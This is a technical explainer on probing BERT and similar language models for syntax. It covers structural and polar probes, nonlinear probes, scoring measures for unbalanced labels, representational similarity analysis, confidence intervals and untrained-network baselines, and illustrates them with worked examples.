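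Apart from scaling, a bilinear probe's score has the same form as an attention head's query-key score, because q_i · k_j is also a product of two token vectors with a matrix between them. If the probe succeeds, an attention head might be able to find a word's syntactic head in one step, although each attention head in BERT-base can only use matrices of rank 64 or less.

Tenney and colleagues extended probing to phrases with a method they call edge probing. The researcher supplies one or two spans, and the classifier predicts a label. Given "is a global brand", it should answer "verb phrase". Given "Atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun", it should answer "subject". The computation has three steps:

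```
project:   u_i = A e_i + c                        (256 numbers per token)
pool:      r = Σ a_i u_i,   a_i = softmax over the span of (v · u_i)
classify:  p(label) = σ(W · MLP([r1; r2]) + b)
```

The vectors r1 and r2 represent the two spans, each with its own projection, and MLP is a small two-layer network. The formula does not use tokens outside the spans. The same architecture therefore works for parts of speech, phrases, dependencies, and tasks about meaning, such as deciding whether two expressions refer to the same person.

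The drawback is that the researcher supplies the structure, so the classifier only has to label phrases and heads, not find them. The labels are often easy to guess. For example, the relation between "the" and "cat" is almost certainly that of a determiner to its noun. For BERT-base, a probe on context-free word-piece vectors scored 80.1 on dependency relations, compared with 95.1 for a probe on the mixture of layers.

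### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tried to recover the tree itself. They defined the distance between two words as the number of edges on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the work, gives the example "the chef who went to the store was out of food". In the tree, "store" is four edges away from "was", even though it comes right before it in the sentence, while "chef" is one edge away. The full set of distances determines the tree, because two words are linked exactly when the distance between them is 1.

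The probe is a matrix B, which the researchers train so that squared distances between the transformed vectors match distances in the tree:

minimise Σ over sentences of (1/n²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

Here n is the number of words in the sentence and d_T(i, j) is the distance between words i and j in its tree. One matrix has to work for all sentences. A second probe, with its own matrix, matches ‖B h_i‖² to the depth of word i, the number of edges between it and the root. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent, so the depths give the direction of each link, which the distances do not.

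Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but did not settle why. Reif and colleagues later gave a geometric explanation. In their construction, the root is at the origin and every other word is one unit from its head, in a direction perpendicular to all those already used. By Pythagoras's theorem, two words with k edges between them are then √k apart, so their squared distance is k. Plain distances cannot fit every tree. If a head has three dependents, each dependent should be 1 away from the head and 2 away from each of the others. The head would then have to be the midpoint of every pair of dependents, which is impossible.

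### A four-word example

The tree of "the cat will sleep" has three edges: the–cat, cat–sleep and will–sleep. The table gives the true distance between each pair of words, with an invented structural probe prediction in brackets.

| | cat | will | sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 (0.9) | 3 (2.7) | 2 (2.2) |
| cat | | 2 (1.2) | 1 (1.4) |
| will | | | 1 (1.1) |

The six errors add up to 1.9. The training formula counts every pair in both directions and divides by n² = 16, which gives a loss of 3.8 / 16, or about 0.24.

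To get a tree from the predictions, the researcher computes the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way is to add edges from shortest to longest and skip any that would close a loop:

```
the–cat      0.9   add
will–sleep   1.1   add
cat–will     1.2   add   (all four words are now connected)
```

The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true edges that the predicted tree contains. Here it is two out of three, or 67 per cent, because the prediction has cat–will in place of cat–sleep.

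Suppose the depth probe gives "the" 1.9, "cat" 1.1, "will" 0.6 and "sleep" 0.3, where the true depths are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The probe correctly predicts "sleep" as the root because it has the lowest value. In the predicted tree, "the" depends on "cat", "cat" on "will", and "will" on "sleep".

The example also shows two weaknesses of UUAS. First, the predicted tree links each word to the next, so word order alone would score 67 per cent. Even a spanning tree chosen at random contains any given edge with probability 2/n, which is one half for four words and one tenth for twenty. Second, the score depends on the annotation. Under the convention that makes the finite verb the root, cat–will is a true edge and cat–sleep is not, so the same prediction would score 100 per cent. Hewitt and Manning chose distances partly to avoid depending on such conventions, which have little effect on the tree's overall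 layout, but UUAS still counts individual edges.

On newspaper sentences, the probe reached a UUAS of 79.8 on layer 7 of BERT-base and 82.5 on layer 15 of BERT-large, compared with 59.8 on vectors from a recurrent layer with random weights. Shrinking the output of B to 64 or 128 dimensions barely reduced accuracy, so the probe needs only a small part of the vector space to find the trees it does.

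The structural probe's training objective is stricter than its score. In the example, the loss includes an error of 0.3 for "the" and "will", although correcting it would not change the tree. So if the probe scores low, the vectors may still contain the tree in a form that does not fit all the distances. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes the perceptron probe, which has the same parameters but is trained only to make the minimum spanning tree match the true one.

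### Adding the type of relation

"The cat chases the mouse" and "the mouse chases the cat" have the same undirected tree apart from the positions of the words. Depth does not show who chases whom, because both nouns depend on "chases" in both sentences. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed a Polar Probe that also identifies the type of each relation from the direction between the two words' vectors.

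For each true edge, take the difference between the two words' vectors, s = h_head − h_dependent. The probe is again one matrix B. Training keeps the distance loss of the structural probe and adds an angular loss:

(cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)², averaged over pairs of edges, where t = 1 if both edges have the same relation type and 0 otherwise

All subject edges should therefore point the same way, at right angles to all object edges. The researchers gave the angular loss ten times the weight of the distance loss. To label a new edge, they compared its direction with the average direction of each type and chose the type with the largest absolute cosine. The sign of that cosine shows which word is the head.

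The Polar Probe's two losses cannot both reach zero for every sentence, so the probe is a compromise between encoding distances and encoding dependency types. In "big red dog", both adjectives depend on "dog" through the same relation. If both edges have length 1 and point in the same direction, "big" and "red" end up at the same point, although they are two edges apart in the tree.

Despite this compromise, the Polar Probe matched the structural probe's UUAS. On layer 16 of BERT-large, it identified 70.2 per cent of edges correctly, including their type and direction. It scored 62.9 per cent on Llama 2 and 60.6 per cent on Mistral, both text-generating models with 7 billion parameters. Some of this accuracy may come from parts of speech rather than the tree. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that even the raw difference vectors, without any trained matrix, separated relation types well above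 chance, probably because nouns, verbs and other word classes form clusters.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

The main argument for linear probes is that they find information that is easy to extract. BERT's own layers begin with matrix multiplications, so a later layer can pick up a linearly encoded property directly. A linear probe also tests a more definite claim than a deep network does. Hewitt and Manning accept that a deep network would almost certainly recover trees more accurately than their probe, but we would learn less from its success about how the vectors represent those trees.

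The argument for a nonlinear probe is that an encoder need not store grammar linearly. Suppose one coordinate of a verb's vector records whether the subject is plural, and another whether the verb is plural. Subject and verb agree when the two coordinates are equal, and no flat boundary separates the two equal combinations from the two unequal ones. A linear probe would therefore get at most three of the four combinations right, even though the vector contains the information needed to determine agreement, while a network with one hidden layer could get all four.

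A nonlinear probe usually has more capacity than a linear one, so comparing their accuracy does not establish whether the vectors encode syntax nonlinearly. On ELMo, Hewitt and Liang got 89.0 per cent of dependency heads right with a bilinear probe and 92.3 per cent with a one-hidden-layer network. The difference could reflect nonlinear information in the vectors or the network's greater ability to memorize.

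White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tried to avoid this problem by making the structural probe nonlinear without adding parameters. They replaced its distance with one based on a kernel, a function κ that measures how similar two vectors are:

d(i, j)² = κ(i, i) − 2κ(i, j) + κ(j, j)

With the radial-basis-function (RBF) kernel, this becomes

d(i, j)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²)

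where σ is a fixed width. On the final layer of multilingual BERT, the RBF probe had a higher UUAS than the linear probe in all six languages they tested, with an increase from 58.0 to 62.8 in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 in Tamil. They concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly, and pointed out that the RBF kernel resembles the exponential in BERT's attention formula.

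The conclusion does not follow from these scores. The RBF distance rises whenever ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² rises, so for a given matrix B, both probes rank the word pairs in the same order. The minimum spanning tree depends only on that order, so a linear probe with the RBF probe's matrix would produce the same trees and the same UUAS. The improvement must come from training, which led to a better matrix. White and colleagues note that the RBF distance levels off for distant words, which makes training concentrate on close pairs. They also added regularization, a penalty on large values in the matrix.

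Their polynomial kernel is a better test, because it can change the order of the distances. It beat the linear probe in English and Tamil but did worse in Basque, Finnish, Korean and Turkish. These mixed results are weak evidence for nonlinear encoding, but they do not rule it out. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) still lists nonlinear encoding as one possible reason why structural probes fail on long and deeply nested dependencies. Another is that most links in the training data are between adjacent words, which biases the probes towards linking nearby words.

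## Scoring a probe against the majority class

A probe that reads one token at a time gives every word in a sentence a probability, and the researcher has to turn these probabilities into a score. Suppose a probe for the main auxiliary gives these invented values:

| the | cat | that | can | meow | will | sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

If a probability above one half counts as "yes", the probe answers "no" to all seven words. It is right about six of them, so its accuracy is 85.7 per cent, although it has not found the main auxiliary. If the researcher instead takes the highest-scoring word, as Lin and colleagues did, the answer is "will" and the accuracy is 100 per cent.

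### Scoring by sentence and scoring by word

Picking the highest-scoring word gives one answer per sentence. The table shows how often simple strategies would be right in two example sentences from Lin and colleagues: "the cat that can meow will sleep" (7 words) and "the cat that can meow will eat the fish that can swim" (12 words).

| Strategy | 7 words | 12 words |
|---|---|---|
| pick any word at random | 14.3% | 8.3% |
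| pick any auxiliary at random | 50% | 33.3% |
| pick the first auxiliary | 0% | 0% |
| pick the last auxiliary | 100% | 0% |

The table leaves out always answering "no" because that strategy doesn't pick a word, so its score of 85.7 per cent is not a baseline for Lin and colleagues' main-auxiliary scores, which are calculated per sentence. Of the random strategies, picking any auxiliary sets the highest baseline for their probes. A probe that recognized only parts of speech would do the same.

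The right chance level is less obvious for the subject noun. Lin and colleagues call BERT-large's score on compounds worse than chance, which they put at 50 per cent. That is correct for a choice between two nouns, but "the queen bee can sting the boy" has three, and when these probes made errors they selected the object, here "boy". Guessing among the three nouns would be right a third of the time, so a score below 50 per cent is not necessarily worse than chance.

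When a probe is scored word by word, the majority-class baseline rises with sentence length. If one of a sentence's n tokens is the main auxiliary, always answering "no" has an accuracy of 1 − 1/n.

| Scored tokens | n | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|
| the cat will sleep | 4 | 75.0% |
| the cat that can meow will sleep | 7 | 85.7% |
| the same, plus the classification and separator tokens | 9 | 88.9% |
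| the cat that can meow will eat the fish that can swim | 12 | 91.7% |
| the seven-word sentence, padded to 32 tokens | 32 | 96.9% |

Software often pads short sentences with empty tokens so it can process many sentences at once. Neither these tokens nor BERT's two special tokens can be auxiliaries, so including them raises almost any probe's accuracy. Researchers should exclude them from both the probe's score and the baseline.

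For a whole test set, the baseline is 1 minus the ratio of sentences to words. With one four-word sentence and one twelve-word sentence, always answering "no" correctly labels 14 of the 16 words, or 87.5 per cent. Averaging the two sentences' own baselines gives 83.3 per cent, which is too low a baseline for a probe scored on all words pooled.

### Measures for unbalanced labels

Several other measures give more weight to the rare label. They use four counts. True positives (TP) are main auxiliaries that the probe labels "yes", and false negatives (FN) are main auxiliaries that it labels "no". False positives (FP) are other words that it labels "yes", and true negatives (TN) are other words that it labels "no".

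```
precision          =  TP / (TP + FP)
recall             =  TP / (TP + FN)
F1                 =  2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
balanced accuracy  =  ½ · [ TP / (TP + FN)  +  TN / (TN + FP) ]
```

Precision is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of main auxiliaries that it finds. Balanced accuracy averages the recall of the two classes. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) has the same formula as the linguistic bias score of Warstadt and colleagues.

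For the seven-word sentence, always answering "no" gives TP = 0, FN = 1, FP = 0 and TN = 6. Recall and F1 are both 0, and balanced accuracy is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Precision and MCC are both 0/0, which is undefined. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) set MCC to 0 in this case because, when the empty cells are replaced with a small number ε, MCC approaches 0 as ε shrinks. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of when to stop training a classifier, uses the same convention.

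| Words labelled "yes" | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.7% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| all seven | 14.3% | 0.14 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| can | 71.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| can, will | 85.7% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| will | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Labelling both auxiliaries "yes" has the same accuracy as labelling nothing "yes", but their scores differ on the other measures. But a probe can still score well on those measures without using any information about clauses. As the same row shows, a probe that only identified auxiliaries would have a balanced accuracy of 0.92, because five of the six negative words are not auxiliaries and so are easy to label. A stricter test scores the probe only on auxiliaries. In this sentence, labelling both "yes" or both "no" would then be 50 per cent accurate.

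### The baseline for each measure

The majority class is the right baseline for accuracy but not for every measure. To see why, take a classifier that ignores the vectors and answers "yes" at random to a share q of the words. If a share π of the words are main auxiliaries, its scores on a large test set are approximately:

```
accuracy           =  πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)
precision          =  π
recall             =  q
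F1                 =  2πq / (π + q)
balanced accuracy  =  ½ · [ q + (1 − q) ]  =  ½
MCC                =  0
```

If a baseline ignores the input and answers "yes" with probability q, its expected accuracy is linear in q, so accuracy is highest at q = 0 or q = 1, whichever gives the more frequent label. F1 rises with q, so it is highest when the baseline always answers "yes". That gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of positives, or 0.25 when one word in seven is positive. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that this holds for any share of positives. A probe with an F1 of 0.25 may therefore show no progress, even though the majority class scores 0. Recall should be reported with precision, since always answering "yes" gives perfect recall.

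Balanced accuracy and MCC have the same chance level for every q. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, lists this among the properties that make a score easier to interpret, and recommends reporting more than one measure, along with their formulas. The formulas matter because two measures share the name "macro F1". One averages the F1 of each class, while the other averages precision and recall over the classes and then combines them. The two can differ by up to 0.5. Opitz examined 42 overview papers for shared classification tasks, and only 23.8 per cent gave a formula. Under the first definition, a probe that always answers "no" to the seven words has a macro F1 of 0.46, the average of 0 for "yes" and 0.92 for "no".

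Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC over accuracy and F1 because it is high only when a classifier does well on both classes. But MCC also depends on how common the positive class is, as Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, acknowledge. Take a probe that is right about 90 per cent of main auxiliaries and 90 per cent of other words:

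| Sentence length | Balanced accuracy | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 words | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 20 words | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The probe is equally good at both lengths, but the longer sentences contain more words that it can wrongly label "yes". Chicco and colleagues still prefer MCC for many purposes, because balanced accuracy can be high when most "yes" answers are wrong. They advise against using MCC to compare classifiers across datasets with different shares of positives, and show that balanced accuracy, unlike MCC, measures how far a classifier is from random guessing. Balanced accuracy is therefore better for comparing a probe's results on short and long sentences.

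The cut-off for "yes" also affects every measure in the table. Lipton and colleagues show that if the probabilities are accurate, the cut-off that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, so this cut-off is never above 0.5. In the example at the start of the section, a cut-off of 0.35 would have selected only "will". The researcher should choose the cut-off on development data, since choosing it on the test set would inflate the score.

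### A probe that only matched the majority class

In *Picking BERT's Brain*, Lepori and McCoy (2020) asked whether BERT's vector for "is" or "are" encodes the subject of that verb. They generated one set of sentences with a prepositional phrase after the subject, as in "the doctors by the cars are ugly", and another with a relative clause there. The two nouns in each sentence always matched in number, so number didn't indicate which was the subject. Any noun could appear in either position.

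In an appendix, they tried to answer the question with probes. They joined the verb's BERT vector to the static GloVe vector of one other word in the sentence, then used logistic regression to predict whether that word was the verb's subject. They trained it on 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest.

| Sentences | Accuracy | Majority share, as printed | Majority share, calculated | Precision | Recall |
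|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prepositional phrase | .832 | .83 | 5/6 = .833 | .023 | .003 |
| relative clause | .866 | .87 | 6/7 = .857 | 0 | 0 |

An accuracy of .866 might look respectable by itself, but the probe for relative clauses did not find a single subject.

The printed majority share of .87 is slightly wrong, since six sevenths is .857. The probe did not beat the majority class, even though its accuracy of .866 is higher than .857. It had no true positives, so it was right only when the correct label was "no", and at least 86.6 per cent of the labels in its test set must have been "no". This could happen if the researchers divided the data by word pair instead of by sentence, because the test set would then not contain exactly one subject for every seven words. Calculating the baseline from the test set's own labels is safest.

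Probes for the other noun and for the noun that a pronoun refers to also did no better than the majority class. Lepori and McCoy suggest that diagnostic classifiers may be insufficient for this kind of question.

### Why the probe could not find the subject

This section's argument that the probe's form explains its failure is new, but it applies a known result. Building on work by Levy and colleagues, Roller and Erk (2016) show in *Relations such as Hypernymy* that a linear classifier on two concatenated word vectors scores a pair by adding a separate term for each word. It can learn that "animal" is often the more general word in a pair, but it will then accept "sofa" and "animal" as readily as "cat" and "animal".

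The score in the probe of Lepori and McCoy has the same form:

s = a·g + b·h + c

Here g is the candidate word's GloVe vector, h is the verb's BERT vector, and a, b and c are learned. Within a sentence, b·h + c is the same for every candidate, so the ranking of the candidates depends only on a·g. Now take two sentences from the prepositional-phrase set, with h₁ and h₂ as the vectors of "are". To rank the subject above the other noun in both, the probe would need:

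```
the doctors by the cars are ugly:   a·g(doctors) + b·h₁  >  a·g(cars) + b·h₁
the cars by the doctors are ugly:   a·g(cars) + b·h₂     >  a·g(doctors) + b·h₂
```

The verb's terms cancel, leaving two contradictory requirements. Unless the two nouns tie, the probe ranks the correct noun first in exactly one of the two sentences. This holds even if h₁ and h₂ encode the subject perfectly.

The form of the probe also explains why its accuracy was close to the majority share. In the first sentence, the candidates are "the", "doctors", "by", "the", "cars" and "ugly". Four of the six are never subjects, and each noun is the subject about half the time. A probe that uses only the candidate word can get those four right, but its answer for each noun will be right about half the time. Its expected accuracy is therefore (4 + ½ + ½)/6 = 5/6, the same as always answering "no". The verb's term can raise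 or lower all the scores in a sentence together, which could help if the size of the shift depended on the subject. Even then, accuracy could not exceed 11/12.

Recall was near zero, probably because the probe's default settings penalize large weights. The penalty pulls the predicted probability for a noun from one half towards the overall rate of one in six, which puts it below the cut-off. The probe would therefore likely fail whether or not BERT encodes the subject.

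The probe would need a product term like the one in the bilinear probe for dependencies, such as gᵀMh, where M is a learned matrix. The score for "doctors" could then rise when the verb's vector indicates doctors and fall when it indicates cars. *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment* (2018) reports that adding products to joined word vectors helps a classifier capture the similarity between two words. *Path-based vs. Distributional Information in Recognizing Lexical Semantic Relations* (2016) tries a hidden layer for the same problem. Each GloVe vector has 300 numbers and each BERT vector has 768, so M would have 230,400 parameters. The original probe has 1,069, so the new one would have more room to memorize. Lepori and McCoy have published their sentences and code, so anyone could run this test.

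### Comparing similarities instead

Lepori and McCoy mainly used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists use to compare patterns of brain activity. RSA requires no trained classifier. If the vector for "are" encodes the subject, the vectors for "are" in two sentences with similar subjects should be similar.

They began with the verb's vector from the last layer of BERT-base. For comparison, they built three simpler vectors for each sentence by joining the verb's GloVe vector to that of the subject, of the other noun, or of a random noun that was not in the sentence. The analysis then had four steps:

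1. Draw 200 sentences at random.
2. For each of the 19,900 pairs of sentences, calculate how different the two BERT vectors are. Do the same for each of the three simpler kinds of vector.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the list of BERT differences and each of the other three lists.
4. Repeat the process with 100 random samples and average the correlations.

| Sentences | Subject | Other noun | Random noun |
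|---|---|---|---|
| prepositional phrase | .524 | .478 | .440 |
| relative clause | .667 | .651 | .600 |

The random noun had a fairly high correlation because half of every constructed vector represents the verb, and "is" differs from "are", so only the differences within a row are informative. The subject had the highest correlation in both sets, so the vectors do seem to contain the information that the probes failed to find. The other noun also had a higher correlation than a random one, which suggests that the verb's vector reflects both nouns.

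This result is weaker evidence for hierarchy than it may seem, because the subject is the first noun in every sentence, and a vector that encoded the first noun would produce the same pattern. Lepori and McCoy point out that the other noun is closer to the verb, so a preference for nearby words cannot explain the result.

Their experiment on pronouns avoids this problem. In "the person believes that the politician loves himself", "himself" refers to the second noun, while "him" would refer to the first. BERT's pronoun vectors matched the correct noun better than the other noun in both cases, scoring .717 against .696 for reflexives such as "himself" and .726 against .715 for ordinary pronouns. Neither a "first noun" rule nor a "nearest noun" rule fits both results, although the differences are small.

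In a third experiment, Lepori and McCoy compared the classification token's vector with the GloVe vectors of single words. For sentences such as "the person moves a lamp", the correlation was .301 for the verb, .185 for the object and .113 for the subject. The high value for the verb fits dependency trees that have the main verb as their root. They have no explanation for why the object scored higher than the subject.

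RSA shows which of several descriptions best fits the overall pattern of similarities but, unlike probing, does not measure how often one could identify the subject of a particular sentence. *Metric Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles* (Jalouzot, 2025) applies a related method, which uses learned distances, to BERT and describes it as more robust than popular decoding methods.

### Uncertainty

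Lepori and McCoy report that all the differences in the table above are significant at p < .001. Their test compares results across the 100 random samples of 200 sentences each. These 20,000 draws come from fewer than 1,900 sentences, so each sentence appears about eleven times on average. The test therefore shows that the result is stable within this set of sentences, but not that it would hold for other words or sentence types.

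Probe scores have the same problem when the test sentences come from a small grammar. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for an accuracy p on N sentences is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/N)

For an accuracy of 85 per cent on 10,000 sentences, the formula gives an interval of plus or minus 0.7 percentage points. Counting individual words instead of sentences would make the interval narrower, although the words in a sentence are not independent. The formula assumes that the sentences are independent, but the probe's results on sentences built from the same template are likely to be correlated.

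The grammar of Lin and colleagues has three forms of relative clause. Imagine that these forms are equally common and that a probe is always right on two of them and always wrong on the third. Its accuracy is 66.7 per cent, and the formula gives an interval of plus or minus 0.9 points for 10,000 sentences. To allow for the templates, the researcher can use a bootstrap that resamples whole templates:

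1. Draw three forms at random from the three, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the accuracy on all the sentences of the drawn forms.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

One draw in 27 contains only the form on which the probe fails, and eight in 27 contain only forms on which it succeeds, so the interval runs from 0 to 100 per cent. Ten thousand sentences are enough to estimate accuracy on these three forms, but they can't support a claim about relative clauses in general because they cover so few forms. For the compound nouns, one would resample compounds, and there were only six.

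The random seed, which sets the probe's initial weights and the order of the training sentences, is another source of variation. A logistic regression trained until its loss stops falling often reaches nearly the same weights whatever the seed, but Lin and colleagues trained theirs for only one pass over the data. Their training sentences also fit more than one rule, so two probes could do equally well on the development set and differ on the generalization set. They report one accuracy per layer and mention no repeated runs. Running ten seeds per layer would take little compute, because the researcher can store BERT's vectors and reuse them. Measuring how much the result depends on BERT's own training run would require several separately trained encoders.

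To compare two layers, the researcher should score both on each resample of the templates and calculate an interval for the difference between their scores. Some templates are harder than others at every layer, and this variation largely cancels out in the difference. One layer can therefore be reliably better even when the two layers' separate intervals overlap.

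## Baselines that show what pretraining added

A probe can beat the majority-class baseline without using context. BERT's input embeddings contain only each token's word piece, position and segment, but a probe trained on them can learn to label "can", "will", "would" and "could" as main auxiliaries and every other word as something else. In "the cat will sleep", this rule gets all four words right, while the majority-class baseline, which always answers "no", gets three.

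Researchers find out what pretraining added by comparing the probe with baselines that have less information. A baseline score as high as the probe's refutes the claim in the last column.

| Baseline | What it has to work with | Claim it can refute |
|---|---|---|
| word-type lookup | each word's most frequent label in the training data | the score depends on the vectors |
| input embedding | word pieces and positions | the score depends on context |
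| position alone | each token's place in the sentence | the score depends on the words |
| linear chain | which words are neighbours | the predicted tree goes beyond word order |
| untrained network | the whole sentence, mixed by random weights | the score is due to pretraining |

### Words and positions without context

A lookup baseline, which gives each word its most common training label, needs no vectors. In the ambiguous training set of Lin and colleagues, main auxiliaries outnumber embedded ones by an estimated six to one, so the lookup would label every auxiliary "yes", meaning main. In "the cat that can meow will sleep", "can" and "will" would therefore get the same label, and a random choice between them would be right half the time.

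A linear probe on the input embeddings (layer 0) has more information than the lookup but should do worse, because it can fit the ambiguous training labels by favouring early auxiliaries and will then pick "can". A probe on a later layer can therefore beat the layer 0 probe and still do worse than the lookup.

To separate word information from position information, Lin and colleagues tested the input embedding with and without its position vector in their experiment on finding the n-th token. The version with positions was among the most accurate, the version without them was the worst, and all 12 layers of BERT-base scored between the two.

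### Why random networks score well

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained and untrained LSTMs on part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags, and supertagging, with 1,327. A supertag describes how a word combines with the phrases around it. The supertag of a transitive verb, for example, shows that the verb needs an object on its right and a subject on its left. A sequence of supertags leaves only a few possible trees for a sentence, so supertagging is close to parsing.

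Zhang and Bowman probed networks trained to translate, predict words, predict the neighbouring sentence or reproduce their input, as well as untrained networks with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1. Their probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and they trained it on about 50,000 labelled sentences, or on 10 or 1 per cent of them. The table compares the lookup with the better layer of an untrained network and the better layer of a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences.

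| Task | Probe data | Lookup | Untrained | Trained | Trained minus untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 3.2 |
| part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 | 5.6 |
| part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

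With all the training data, the untrained network beats the lookup by almost 14 points on supertags. Zhang and Bowman attribute this to the network's random weights, which preserve the identity of each word and mix in the identities of its neighbours, so the probe can memorize which combinations of words go with which tags. A small training set contains too few of these combinations, and the untrained network falls below the lookup.

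They tested this explanation by training probes to identify a nearby word, such as the word two places to the left, from a single hidden vector. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any trained network. Trained networks therefore do well on the tagging tasks for some reason other than preserving the identities of neighbouring words. Engineers have long used random mixing in reservoir computing, where they train only a classifier on the output of a fixed, random recurrent network.

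The results for the input embeddings were similar. With all the data, random word vectors did as well as trained ones, and both matched the lookup, because a probe can learn a separate label for each common word. With 1 per cent of the data, the trained vectors of the large language model scored 89.7 on part of speech and the random ones 79.1, probably because pretraining gives similar words similar vectors, which lets the probe label words it has rarely or never seen.

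In this experiment, the gain from pretraining therefore depends on the number of labelled sentences. For part of speech, it is 3 points with all the data and 20 points with 1 per cent of it. The larger gap shows that pretraining made the information much easier to learn from a few examples. Researchers who report only the result with all the data would miss this.

The type of probe also affects the gap. Hewitt and Liang compared the first layer of ELMo with an untrained recurrent layer that read the same word vectors. The difference in finding each word's head was 9.8 points with a bilinear probe and 6.0 with a one-hidden-layer network, which can learn more of the task by itself.

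A trained network can also score below an untrained one. Zhang and Bowman found that the second layer of a network trained to predict the neighbouring sentence scored only 44.3 on part of speech, while an untrained network scored 90.5. Training can discard or obscure details about individual words that the training task does not require. For the same reason, similar scores from trained and untrained networks are ambiguous. ELMo's second layer scored 96.6 on part of speech and Hewitt and Liang's untrained layer scored 96.3, but results on Hewitt and Liang's control tasks suggest that the probe relied much more on word identity in the untrained layer.

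### Baselines for the structural probe

For whole trees, the simplest baseline is a chain that links each word to the next. Its UUAS is the share of true edges that join neighbouring words. Hewitt and Manning compared this chain with three kinds of vectors that should not encode trees. The first were ELMo's context-free word vectors, which do not encode word position. The second were weighted averages of those vectors over the sentence, with a word d places away weighted in proportion to 1/2^d. The third came from an untrained recurrent layer applied to the word vectors.

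The last column below, calculated from their scores, gives a lower bound on the share of true edges outside the chain that each probe found. The chain contains 48.9 per cent of the true edges. Even if a probe found all of these, the rest of its score must come from the other 51.1 per cent. BERT-base therefore found at least (79.8 − 48.9) / 51.1, or 60 per cent, of the edges outside the chain.

| Vectors | UUAS | Root found | Edges outside the chain, at least |
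|---|---|---|---|
| none (linear chain) | 48.9 | 2.9% | 0% |
| word vectors | 26.8 | 54.3% | no bound |
| weighted averages | 51.7 | 54.3% | 5% |
| untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 64.4% | 21% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5% | 55% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0% | 60% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4% | 66% |

The chain baseline shows that BERT's score does not come only from linking neighbouring words. Context-free word vectors already identify the root in more than half of the sentences, probably because most roots are verbs, so finding the root needs a different baseline. Hewitt and Manning found that the trees from the untrained recurrent layer differed from the chain mostly in simple ways.

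The 17.2-point difference between ELMo and the untrained recurrent layer is the clearest measure of what training added, because the two share an architecture and word vectors. Those word vectors were already trained, so the difference measures only the effect of training the recurrent layer. BERT-base beats the same baseline by 20.0 points, but it also has a different architecture, different word vectors and more layers. The table doesn't include an untrained BERT to compare it with.

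Another baseline skips training the probe and builds trees from the distances between the raw vectors. Diego-Simón and colleagues (2025) studied BERT-large, Mistral and Llama 2, and found that trained structural probes were far more accurate overall than either this baseline or the chain. But the probes did only about as well as the raw vectors on links whose head was ten levels deep in the tree. In simple sentences, putting three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. An average over all links hides these failures, so researchers should also report scores by distance and depth.

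### Untrained versions of BERT

In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) built a baseline by replacing the weights of the model's attention layers with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They kept the trained word-piece and position embeddings.

| UUAS | Linear chain | Random layers | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.5 | 57.4 | 80.1 |
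| Arabic | 57.1 | 49.8 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 41.1 | 66.3 |
| average of 11 languages | 47.9 | 52.9 | 76.8 |

The trained layers added 22.7 points in English. The chain did better than the random layers in Arabic, Chinese, Farsi and Indonesian, so Chi and colleagues measured the improvement in each language from whichever baseline was stronger. The average improvement was 22.0 points. The English chain scored 41.5 in their study and 48.9 in the earlier one, which used a different corpus and dependency convention, so a baseline score from one study cannot be reused in another.

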